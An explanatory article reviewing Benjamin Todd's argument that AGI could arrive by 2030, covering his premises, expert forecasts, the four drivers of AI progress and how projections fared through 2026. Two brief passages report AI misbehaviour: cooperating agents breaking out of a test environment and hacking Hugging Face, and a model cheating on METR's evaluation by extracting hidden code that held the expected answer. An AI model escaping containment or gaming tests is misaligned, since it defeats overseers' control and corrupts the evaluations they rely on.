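# Benjamin Todd's case that AGI could arrive by 2030

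## What the article argues, what it means by AGI, and the forecasts it cites

"The case for AGI by 2030" is a 2025 article by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on using their careers to work on large global problems. Todd uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean, roughly, AI that matches human performance at most knowledge work. He argues that the methods behind recent AI progress will probably keep producing gains until at least 2028, and that this could lead to AI able to speed up AI research. If it does not, he thinks progress will most likely slow after about 2030. Todd has written about AGI since 2014 but calls himself a non-expert, and his argument draws on other people's data on computing power, test scores and costs.

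80,000 Hours published the article on 21 March 2025 as the first chapter of a guide for newcomers. The guide's summary, *Why AGI could be here soon*, goes on to give advice about changing careers and donating. Todd posted the article on Substack on 6 April, and it appeared at about the same time on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. When a reader there asked what the article was for, Todd answered that, in his experience, people most often took the risks of powerful AI seriously because they believed it would arrive soon. A podcast version, *The Case for AGI by 2030*, followed in May. In its introduction, Todd says that AGI before 2030 is not guaranteed, but that one can make "a surprisingly good argument for it".

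Todd revised the article in October 2026, and the original web page no longer carries the 2025 text. The retitled version, 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, has newer quotations, a stricter definition of AGI and three scenarios instead of two. Todd now projects AI that can complete projects lasting several months, up from several weeks. He also removed a study that reported that an AI tool made top materials scientists 80% faster at finding new materials. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology had investigated the paper and said it had no confidence in the data.

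### The argument in four premises

A few technical terms recur throughout. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model. Effective compute multiplies this by the gain from better algorithms, combining both kinds of progress in one number. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, which produces a base model by teaching it to predict very large amounts of data. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to repeat behaviour that scored well, such as reasoning that reached a correct answer. Test-time compute is the compute a model uses while working on a question. Agent scaffolding is software that gives a model memory, tools and a loop of planning and acting, so that it can carry out multi-step tasks.

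Researchers compare models by scoring them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

Todd's argument then runs as follows.

1. Four drivers of progress will continue until 2028 and perhaps until 2032: larger base models, reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason, more test-time compute, and better agent scaffolding.
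2. If past trends hold over that period, AI will surpass people at coding and scientific reasoning and will complete projects of several weeks on its own.
3. AI of that kind could speed up AI research, whether or not anyone calls it AGI, and so lead to far more capable systems.
4. Money, chips, electricity and the supply of researchers cannot keep growing at present rates much beyond 2030.

Todd concludes that we will see either AGI by about 2030 or a marked slowdown. Premises 1 and 4 determine the timing because they concern how long the rapid growth lasts. Premises 2 and 3 support the claim that the growth could end in AGI, so someone who rejects them would expect the slowdown, which Todd also considers a real possibility. He thinks the most likely way this would happen is that AI stays poor at messy tasks, meaning work that is ill-defined, takes a long time, depends on a lot of context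 and offers no quick check of success. AI might then remain a tool, though a much better one than in 2025.

### How confident Todd is

Todd argues that it would be "clearly overconfident" to put the chance of AGI before 2030 below 10%. He also makes the bolder claim that the two scenarios are roughly 50:50, although his estimate varies between 30% and 80% depending on the day. He thinks the heads of the AI companies are probably too optimistic, but that the evidence is good enough to take their position very seriously.

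A critic who puts the chance at 15% rejects the even odds but accepts the first claim, and much of the practical case needs only that claim. Todd compares the situation to an aeroplane that 30% of experts expect to explode: nobody would board it just because the other 70% disagree. The comparison shows why a modest probability can justify preparation, but it gives no reason to believe that the probability is 50%. Todd offers no calculation for that figure. It is a judgement about how far the trends will run, and its daily range of 50 percentage points suggests that the evidence constrains it only loosely. In June 2025 his publisher, 80,000 Hours (2025), sent its newsletter subscribers a follow-up on the reasons to expect a longer path, and granted "a good chance" that AGI will not arrive by 2030.

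By October 2026, Todd's revised article for 80,000 Hours gave a 40% chance to transformative AI within the next few years, 30% to a slower route that arrives before 2036, and 30% to everything else, including decades of more ordinary progress. These figures assume no major pause, and each can move by 25 points from day to day. Todd also puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%. The new fast scenario ends in about 2029, so some of the old "by around 2030" probability now falls under the slower route, and the drop from 50% to 40% on the fast outcome does not show that he lost confidence.

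### Four meanings of AGI

Todd treats the line between AGI and lesser systems as arbitrary and says that his conclusions often do not depend on the exact definition. This is true of his broad claim that something of great consequence could arrive by 2030, but the date does depend on the definition, as his remarks on four definitions show.

| What counts as AGI | Todd's answer in 2025 to "by 2030?" |
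|---|---|
| Better reasoning than almost anyone, given an hour | Basically here already |
| A meaningful contribution to AI research | Roughly even odds; the event he prefers to forecast |
| Human-level performance at most knowledge work | A realistic possibility, with no separate figure |
| Almost all remote work, done more cheaply than a person | May well take longer, because many small obstacles remain |

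The research definition matters most to the argument, since premise 3 depends on it. Todd's rough threshold is that a team of researchers with AI help is more than twice as productive as a team without it. That would be like doubling the research workforce, which he thinks might be enough to start a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. A system could meet this threshold even if it couldn't do most office jobs, so the feedback loop could begin before AI had changed much of the economy.

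80,000 Hours' revised article opens by defining AGI as a system "capable of doing almost all cognitive tasks better than humans". This is a stricter standard than in the 2025 version, which required only that AGI match people at most knowledge work. Any comparison of Todd's forecasts in the two versions has to account for this change.

### What company leaders and other forecasters expected

The article opens with opinions about when AGI will arrive, though its four premises do not depend on them. In November 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "the rate of progress continues", and by January 2025 he was saying that his company knew how to build AGI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected powerful capabilities in two to three years. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had shortened his estimate from "as soon as 10 years" to three to five. Todd asks whether this is hype and then turns to the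 evidence about the four drivers.

Todd examined other forecasters in a companion review published on the same day, *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?* (2025). The review covers five groups, including users of the forecasting site Metaculus, superforecasters (people with an exceptional record at predicting political and economic events), and Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters who had studied AI more closely. It now exists in updated form as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

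| Group and date of forecast | Forecast | Todd's main reservations |
|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders, January 2025 | 25% by 2026, with no clear definition | Interest in hype; too optimistic before |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | 25% by about 2032, 50% by 2047 | Inconsistent answers; too pessimistic before |
| Metaculus users, around the start of 2025 | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2031 | Definition requires robotics but no long projects |
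| Superforecasters, 2022 | 25% by 2047 | Little knowledge of AI; answered before ChatGPT |
| Samotsvety, 2023 | About 28% by 2030 | Members already took an interest in AI |

Todd concluded that experts regard AGI before 2030 as a realistic possibility, though many expect it much later. He stressed that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years. But 80,000 Hours notes that Metaculus users have since moved both of their dates two years later, to 2029 and 2033 as of February 2026.

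Commenters on the EA Forum criticized this part of the article more than any other. One called the quotations a weak opening because the head of a company that needs investors has an incentive to promise fast results, and added that nobody relies on tobacco executives to say whether tobacco is safe. Todd replied that someone who wants to know how fast cars will be in five years could reasonably ask the car industry. He said he would neither defer to the company leaders nor ignore them, and that his argument did not depend on them.

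Another commenter found it suspicious that Amodei's forecast was two to three years in 2023 and still two to three years in 2025. A defender of Amodei pointed out that the forecasts described different systems. In 2023 he meant a model that could pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation, and in 2025 he meant "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

The critics could also point to later forecasts than the leaders'. In the researchers' survey, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of AI automating all human jobs by 2116, and the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2081. Todd answered that the superforecasters had made their estimates in 2022, had already been badly wrong about the growth of compute, and had earned their reputation on near-term political questions. He called the researchers' answers inconsistent because they also gave a 25% chance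 that AI would do every task better than a person by 2032, and a job is only a bundle of tasks. The superforecasters' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of the 2022 tournament that produced their figures, reports that the spread of their estimates for the date of advanced AI shrank by 38% as they deliberated in teams, while the spread among the subject experts grew by 35%.

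The most damaging objection was that Todd gave expert opinion more weight when it favoured his thesis. The commenter who raised it asked why he quoted three executives at the top of the article if researchers' forecasts deserve little weight because research and forecasting are different skills. The objection has some merit, since Todd's own review lists a lack of forecasting expertise among the company leaders' weaknesses too, alongside their incentives and their record of optimism. His best answer is that he quoted their claims in order to test them. That answer defends the four premises, but it means the survey of opinion can show only that AGI by 2030 is not a fringe view.

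### How the forecasts turned out

Eighteen months later, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked whose forecasts had been right. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had done better but still underestimated it. Company leaders had mostly been slightly too optimistic, as what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

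Several of the comparisons come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Most forecasters expected the time horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but models reached that in April. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July.

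The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who had predicted this, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy". Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by this point.

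A commenter on the forum took Anthropic's projection of $34.5 billion in revenue for 2027 as a sign that the companies did not believe their own talk of AGI. By September 2026, on Todd's figures, Anthropic was already earning revenue at a rate of about $65 billion a year. Because its projection to investors had been too low, modest revenue plans are weaker evidence that AGI is distant.

Other reviews of past forecasts are more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts from a survey with the actual results for 2025. Most were close. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, respondents expected 40% and the best model scored 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, they expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. The only large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where they were off by 20 points.

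So "almost everyone" is too strong for forecasts one year ahead. FrontierMath forecasts depended heavily on when people made them. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that people who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24%, gave a median forecast for the end of 2025 that was already out of date by the end of 2024. Those who answered after the announcement gave much higher figures. Yet in August 2025 Todd still expected only 32% by the end of 2026, and most of the LEAP panel expected less.

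Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo scored their own scenario of a very rapid rise to superhuman AI. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had described, and later raised that figure to about 75%. The company leaders' forecasts look less accurate under strict deadlines than in Todd's account. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned online tracker from AI Forecast Ledger, marks as missed both Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Altman's forecast fits Todd's rule of thumb, since many software engineers came to rely on coding agents in early 2026, a few months late.

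Most of these checks use benchmarks or revenue, and neither directly measures how much of a person's job AI can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores, including an extrapolation Todd had posted, with figures OpenAI and Google released on work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. So a forecaster who underestimated benchmark progress could still be right that AGI, meaning AI that can do most knowledge work, is further off than the benchmarks imply. None of the forecasts that put AGI in the 2030s or later has reached its predicted date yet.

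## The four drivers of AI progress

Todd prefers to forecast from the causes of progress rather than expert opinion. Broadly, those causes are more compute and better algorithms, which he divides into four drivers. In 2025, he projected each driver to 2028.

| Driver | Todd's projection for 2024–2028 |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 300,000 times more effective compute |
| Reinforcement learning | Perhaps a 40,000-fold increase |
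| Test-time compute | 100,000 times more thinking on valuable tasks |
| Agent scaffolding | From one-hour tasks to tasks of several weeks, perhaps |

The four drivers are not independent, because they all need the same chips. Todd acknowledges in his notes that a company might delay a larger base model to spend more on reinforcement learning or running its models. He trusts the trend in total compute more than any forecast of how companies will divide it.

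### Pretraining

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During pretraining it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The training program compares the prediction with the real text, adjusts the parameters to make a better prediction more likely, and repeats this trillions of times. More compute makes it possible to train models with more parameters on more text. By 2020 researchers had published evidence of a scaling law, in which each tenfold increase in compute reduces the model's prediction error by a similar amount. Scores on many tests have also risen as compute has increased.

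Todd's favourite illustration is a 2022 claim by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that no text could teach a model that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. According to 80,000 Hours, GPT-3.5 could answer a question about this fairly consistently within a few months, and GPT-4 answered it easily.

The projection to 2028 multiplies two trends. Training compute had been growing by slightly more than four times a year, because spending rose 2.5 times, chips became 1.3 times faster and a better fit between chips and AI work added another factor of 1.3. Meanwhile, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance tenfold every two years, or about threefold a year. Together they make effective compute grow about 12 times a year. Over the five years after GPT-4's release in 2023, this gives:

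- raw compute: 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 ≈ 1,000 times GPT-4's
- algorithms: tenfold every two years for five years ≈ 300 times
- effective compute: 1,000 × 300 = 300,000 times GPT-4's

The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was equally large. GPT-2 could barely stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs. Todd estimated that the 2028 training run would cost roughly $6 billion to $10 billion.

The algorithmic half of this sum is harder to verify. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post whose writer claims no expertise, attributes the gains in core learning algorithms since 2018 to the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, plus perhaps another tenfold gain. The post counts some other kinds of improvement separately, so it does not contradict a threefold annual gain. But if one design change produced much of the past gain, extrapolating that gain smoothly is less reliable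 than it looks.

The main objection to this driver was that larger models would bring diminishing returns, perhaps because good text was running out. Todd replied that, according to the best analysis he had found, there would be enough data for a training run of this size by 2028. By late 2025 there was some evidence for the objection. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series of critiques of AI scaling, noted in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that pretraining had grown little since GPT-4. OpenAI had scaled it up another tenfold for GPT-4.5 and then quietly retired the model.

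Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in July 2026, says that Anthropic's Mythos model brought a sudden jump on the company's internal index of capabilities, with about six months of progress in three. He thinks the most likely cause is a new pretraining run, and repeats a rumour that Mythos has about five times as many parameters as Anthropic's previous models. Progress returned to its earlier rate over the next two months, even though Anthropic's staff were using Mythos in their research. That fits a one-time gain from size better than a lasting acceleration, though Wiblin stresses that he has only two data points. He expects similar jumps every year or two, whenever a company can afford a new largest model.

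Mythos is good evidence that larger base models still help, but weaker evidence that they will grow as fast as Todd projected. In his revised article for 80,000 Hours, Todd concedes that pretraining has scaled somewhat more slowly, which he attributes to more effective ways to use compute. He keeps the figure of 300,000 for 2028, but elsewhere in the article he describes clusters that could train a model with 100 times GPT-4's raw compute. With the same gain from algorithms, the figure would be about 30,000.

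### Reinforcement learning

Companies first used reinforcement learning to make chatbots helpful. People rated a model's answers, and training made answers like the highly rated ones more common. Training a model to reason replaces the human rater with an automatic check:

1. The model receives a problem with a checkable answer, such as a maths puzzle.
2. It writes out a chain of reasoning and gives an answer.
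3. A program checks the answer.
4. If the answer is correct, the training program adjusts the parameters to make that kind of reasoning more likely.

Before 2023 this did not seem to work. Models made so many mistakes in each step that they rarely reached a correct answer, so there was little to reinforce. In 2024 OpenAI applied the method to GPT-4o and produced o1, which roughly matched people with PhDs on difficult science questions in their own fields. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reproduced many of o1's results with a simple version of the process. Its R1 model learned to backtrack and weigh several hypotheses without being programmed to. Todd estimated that this stage of R1's training used only about $1 million of compute, which left a lot of room for growth.

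The method also eases the shortage of training data. A company can give a model 100,000 maths problems, keep only the correct solutions and train the next model on them. That model solves harder problems, and its correct solutions become further training data. Critics had warned that models trained on AI-written text would degrade. Todd answers that checking the solutions removes the bad examples, and that the data contains complete chains of reasoning, which are rare in text from the internet.

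In his table, Todd estimates that reinforcement learning could grow by a factor of 40,000, which he marks with a question mark. His footnote gives a range of 400 to 400,000, but the inputs listed there produce a narrower range.

| Input | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Spending rises from $1–10 million to $1 billion | × 100 | × 1,000 |
| Chips become more efficient | × 4 | × 4 |
| Algorithms become more efficient | × 100 | × 100 |
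| A larger model costs more to run | ÷ 100 | ÷ 10 |
| Result | 400 | 40,000 |

Todd's upper figure of 400,000 leaves out the cost of running a larger model. The 40,000 in his main table is therefore the top of the range his inputs support, and the geometric midpoint of that range is 4,000.

A more important limit has since emerged, which is reinforcement learning's share of training compute. In 2024 that share was tiny, so companies could expand reinforcement learning much faster than their total budgets. According to 80,000 Hours, it is now more than half. Raising it further could at most double the compute used for reinforcement learning, which after that can grow only as fast as training compute as a whole.

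Ord argues that reinforcement learning is also a very inefficient use of compute. In pretraining, the model learns from every token, gaining at most 16 bits of information early on and perhaps three bits later. In reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail task, the model gains at most one bit from a long chain of reasoning, because it learns only whether it succeeded. These chains exceeded 10,000 tokens for models of o1's generation, and Ord guesses that the longest agent tasks take a million or more. He concludes in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay that the model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less per unit of compute than in pretraining.

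These are upper limits on what a model could learn. Ord acknowledges that partial credit could supply more than one bit, and that learning that a method worked may be far more useful than learning the exact wording of an internet comment. He reconciles the theory with the success of reasoning models by suggesting that reinforcement learning trades breadth for depth. As a precedent, he cites DeepMind's game-playing systems, one of which was superhuman at Go but could not play noughts and crosses against a child.

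Ord also tried to measure the inefficiency in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, which compares two charts OpenAI published for o1. A hundredfold increase in thinking time raised the model's score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times more thinking takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Ord says companies could make such increases only because they started from almost nothing, and that further ones will soon be impractical.

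Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes through longer answers, but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of its charts, and Ord had few points from which to estimate the slope. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one smaller-scale experiment, a newer method improved more than twice as fast with added compute as an older one. OpenAI also had little reason to economise while this stage of training was cheap.

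So far, results in mathematics have favoured Todd's view over the critics'. Models had all but solved the FrontierMath problems by September 2026, far sooner than he had forecast. This is also compatible with Ord's view, since he expected strong gains wherever companies concentrated their training. A harder test is whether those gains spread to other kinds of task. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls a hope that training on maths and code would also teach models to book flights or organise events, and reports that this mostly did not happen. Todd sees some spillover, such as o1's improvement at legal reasoning, and expects AI graders to help where no automatic check exists. Six months later, Wiblin still thought that outsiders had almost no idea how large the spillovers were.

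### Test-time compute

A model that reasons reliably can make use of more thinking time. Todd estimates that GPT-4o could usefully think for about a minute and o1 for about an hour, meaning o1 could produce as much reasoning as a person does in an hour, or about 10,000 tokens. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy rose steadily as its thinking time increased a hundredfold, but each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute by about the same factor.

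Another approach is to have the model attempt a problem 10, 100 or 1,000 times and choose the most common answer. Developers can then make some of the gain permanent by training a new model to give the improved answers immediately, letting that model think for a long time, and repeating the process. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at Go in essentially this way. Go has a clear winner, but the method is harder to apply where nobody can easily tell whether longer thinking has produced a better answer.

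Todd inferred that a buyer in 2026 could pay 100,000 times the normal price for performance that would otherwise arrive in 2028. He based this on an older Epoch AI estimate which, in his summary, equates that much extra thinking with 1,000 times more training compute. The passage he quotes is more modest, mentioning a hundredfold increase only "in some cases".

Even so, very long thinking has produced results. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI's models produced more than 100 billion tokens while solving a Millennium Prize problem. A person thinking nonstop at 10,000 tokens an hour would need over 1,100 years to produce as many.

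The objection to this driver is that it is expensive. A company pays for training once, but it pays for thinking whenever someone uses the model. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord examined how much AI agents cost per hour of human work replaced. Using a chart from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, he found that agents became much more expensive near the limit of their abilities. OpenAI's o3 cost about $40 an hour at its most economical and $350 at its full time horizon of 1.5 hours, compared with $120 for a human engineer. If hourly costs kept rising this way, METR's trend would show what was possible well before it was affordable. Ord acknowledged that his sample was small and that the prices for OpenAI's models might be too high.

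In January 2026 Wiblin argued, based on Ord's work, that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from giving them more time to think, and that the world did not have enough chips to repeat that increase. On this view, much of the progress since 2024 was a one-time gain.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then examined METR's data task by task. For each model, it selected tasks that the model had solved and that were about as long as its time horizon, then divided the cost of the AI's work by the cost of a person's. The ratio stayed at around 3% as horizons grew from minutes to hours. The models cost more to run because they were doing longer tasks, for which people would also have charged more.

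The two results differ because Ord divided the budget a model needed for its best overall performance by its time horizon. That budget had to cover tasks much longer than the horizon, so the division overstated the cost of typical tasks. Redwood found that GPT-5 solved tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, whereas Ord's method implied a budget of over $10. Redwood's figure may be somewhat low, since models probably succeed more often on the cheaper tasks of any given length. But when Redwood capped spending at 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons still doubled about every three months.

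By July, Wiblin had partly withdrawn his claim and no longer expected the cost of thinking to hold AI back much in the next few years. He added that because a model cost 3% as much as a person, users could get one more boost by letting it think about 30 times longer, at which point the costs would be equal. The gain might be small, since people and models both get less from each extra hour on the same problem.

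High initial prices also fall. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of roughly five to ten each year, though it warns that cheaper models may do better on benchmarks than in real use. Redwood's analysis is the better evidence for coding tasks because it measures the cost of the tasks themselves. The hardest research problems may still cost an enormous amount the first time a model solves them.

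### Agent scaffolding

Scaffolding turns a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, into an agent that keeps working towards a goal. After each action, such as a web search or a code edit, the agent records the result and revises its plan, until it reaches the goal or gives up.

Small errors add up quickly in such a loop. Todd gives the example of booking a hotel, which takes tens of steps. If an agent completes each step correctly 90% of the time, its chance of completing 20 steps in a row is 12%. At 99% per step, the chance is 82%. An agent with 90% reliability has an even chance of completing about seven steps, compared with about 69 for one with 99% reliability. Cutting the error rate tenfold makes the feasible task about ten times longer, so a modest improvement in a model can make a useless agent useful.

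The calculation assumes that any error makes the task fail and that errors occur independently. A real agent may notice and correct a mistake, which helps, or it may misunderstand the whole task and fail even if it performs each step reliably.

In 2025 Todd called agency the most uncertain of the four drivers. Good measurements were lacking, and he thought a few serious weaknesses could limit agents' usefulness. He allowed that agents might need a more fundamental breakthrough. He expected progress from better scaffolding, stronger reasoning models and base models trained on more video. Once agents succeeded at some tasks, developers could also apply reinforcement learning to those successes.

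For most of 2025 the doubts seemed justified. OpenAI had called it the "year of agents", and by December many people were mocking the phrase. In October the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed agents as "slop" and thought they would need another decade. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he described them as a powerful alien tool that was shaking his profession. Wiblin says the turning point was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Tens of thousands of programmers found they could give it substantial projects, and some reported that it had built whole apps and games over 10 or 20 hours from a single short prompt.

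Wiblin saw no progress on the missing abilities that sceptics had considered essential, such as continual learning (acquiring new skills on the job). He argues that more compute, data and reinforcement learning made each step reliable enough for long chains of steps to succeed, as Todd's arithmetic would predict. This explanation also suggests that scaffolding contributed less than its place in the list implies and depends heavily on the other three drivers.

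Agents have since spread beyond coding. 80,000 Hours reports that developers now train them to cooperate, and that thousands of agents working together broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Whether agents can do whole jobs, which include messy tasks, is a separate question.

### An undiscovered fifth driver

The last row of Todd's 2025 table is a set of question marks. He expected at least one further driver to appear within four years, because advances as large as reasoning models had been arriving every one or two years. In a section on this idea in his revised article for 80,000 Hours, he argues that researchers look for a new method when they see the returns to an existing one falling, and that they should keep finding new ones as long as compute and research talent keep growing. He mentions work on continual learning and on learning from small amounts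 of data.

Wiblin made a similar point in January 2026, just after setting out his reasons for pessimism. He said companies had scaled up pretraining, then learning from human ratings, then reasoning and thinking time, moving on each time the gains began to shrink. He did not know whether they would find another method to scale or had run out of new ones for a while.

Todd's expectation is cautious compared with the record he describes, since one discovery every year or two would produce two to four in four years. But that record is weak evidence. It covers only a handful of methods, chosen after they had worked, and the total depends on whether reinforcement learning and longer thinking count as two drivers or one. It also comes entirely from years when compute and the number of researchers were growing unusually fast, and it does not show how large the next gain will be. The record does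 give good reason to doubt the prediction, common in 2024, that progress will stop when a single method runs out, but it gives much less support to any particular date for AGI.

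## What the trends predicted, and whether they lead to AGI

To estimate which jobs AI would be able to do, Todd extrapolated benchmark results. He took the best score on each of ten tests at the end of 2024 and roughly projected it to the end of 2026, assuming that the recent rate of improvement would continue. He chose this assumption to be cautious, since he suspected that reinforcement learning might speed progress up. If the projections held, AI would by then code better than people, answer maths and science questions as well as many professional researchers, and complete many day-long computer tasks on its own.

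Five of the ten projections were only that the best models would saturate a test, meaning they would get almost everything right. Four of the other five are more informative.

| Benchmark | End of 2024 | Todd's projection for end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 25% | 50% to saturated | 94% by September 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (3,000 expert-level questions) | 9% | 40% to saturated | Passed 40% in July 2025, with tools |
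| RE-Bench (seven AI research engineering tasks) | Better than experts given two hours | Better than experts given 10–100 hours | METR includes these tasks in its time-horizon tests |
| METR time horizon at 50% success | 30 minutes | 6 hours | Over 16 hours by September 2026 |

The projected range for Humanity's Last Exam was so wide that almost any fast progress would have fallen inside it. Models reached the bottom of the range 17 months early, when xAI reported 44% for Grok 4 Heavy. On RE-Bench, experts still outperformed AI in early 2025 when both had more than about four hours. Todd's argument relies most on the time horizon, the only measure with a single projected figure.

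### Time horizons

The method in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has three steps:

1. METR pays skilled people to attempt more than a hundred software tasks and averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

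A horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than the agent's working time, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks at its 50% horizon. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts can produce successes in the mixed cases, as Wiblin points out, but a company still needs people if the AI never completes a third of the work.

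Todd projected that horizons would grow from 30 minutes to six hours in 24 months. That 12-fold increase is about 3.6 doublings, or one about every seven months, which matches the long-run doubling time of 196 days that METR (2026) reported in January. But according to 80,000 Hours, horizons have doubled every four months since 2024. At that rate, they would double six times in two years, going from 30 minutes to 32 hours.

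By September 2026, after 21 months, the slower trend would have given a horizon of about four hours and the faster one about 19 hours. The measured figure of over 16 hours clearly fits the faster trend better. Two more years at the slower rate would bring the horizon to about 72 hours, or nearly two working weeks, by 2028, while the faster rate would bring it to about 2,000 hours, or a working year.

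The 80% horizon is much shorter, at about three hours in September 2026. Todd has made two six-hour forecasts for the end of 2026. In March 2025 he projected six hours at 50% success, which was far too low. In August 2025 he projected six hours at 80% success, with a likely range of about five to nine. He considers the second forecast on track, though it requires the September figure to double in three or four months.

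METR can no longer measure the leading models precisely, because they complete most of its tasks. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, as METR (2026) explained in a February progress report. By then, an enlarged set was also nearly saturated. Few of the tasks are very long, and for many of those METR has to estimate how long a person would need. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR regards any figure above 16 hours as unreliable.

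Even the bottom of that interval is more than twice the two hours that a seven-month doubling time implied for February 2026. So the measurements are stronger evidence against Todd's original rate than for any particular faster one. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that was much too conservative.

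Cheating also makes the figures less certain. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

### Why Todd's projections were too low

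Looking back in October 2026, Todd judged that about three of the article's projections were on track and three or four had been too slow. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often set his projections halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend held, and he had given too little weight to further acceleration. He also misjudged how test scores rise. The same amount of underlying progress that raises a model's score from 2% to 4% may later raise it from 10% to 20%, where he would have expected 12%.

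Todd separately made formal forecasts for the LEAP panel in August 2025. Besides the 32% for FrontierMath at the end of 2026, he forecast 97% for 2030, a score that models had nearly reached by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but models scored 53% by the end of 2025. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open mathematical problem by the end of 2027, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came 15 months before that deadline. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights.

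Todd's August forecast for FrontierMath was lower than the 50% he got in March by extending the trend. Simple extrapolation was more accurate than his considered judgement, which gives some support to the method behind premise 2. The exception is revenue, where he forecast $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 and now thinks this may be too high.

### Disputed evidence

Readers on the EA Forum challenged several pieces of evidence in the article. One cited a March 2025 test in which researchers gave leading models the problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad just after the contest. Experts graded the full proofs, and no model scored above 5%. This seemed to conflict with OpenAI's claim that o3 could solve 25% of FrontierMath. Todd replied that the researchers had tested the weaker o3-mini rather than o3, and that they had graded proofs, whereas FrontierMath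 checks only final answers.

Later results have made the objection outdated. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote proofs that earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By September 2026, Latent Space had reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest FrontierMath problems. AI has also solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, which had no existing answers to memorise.

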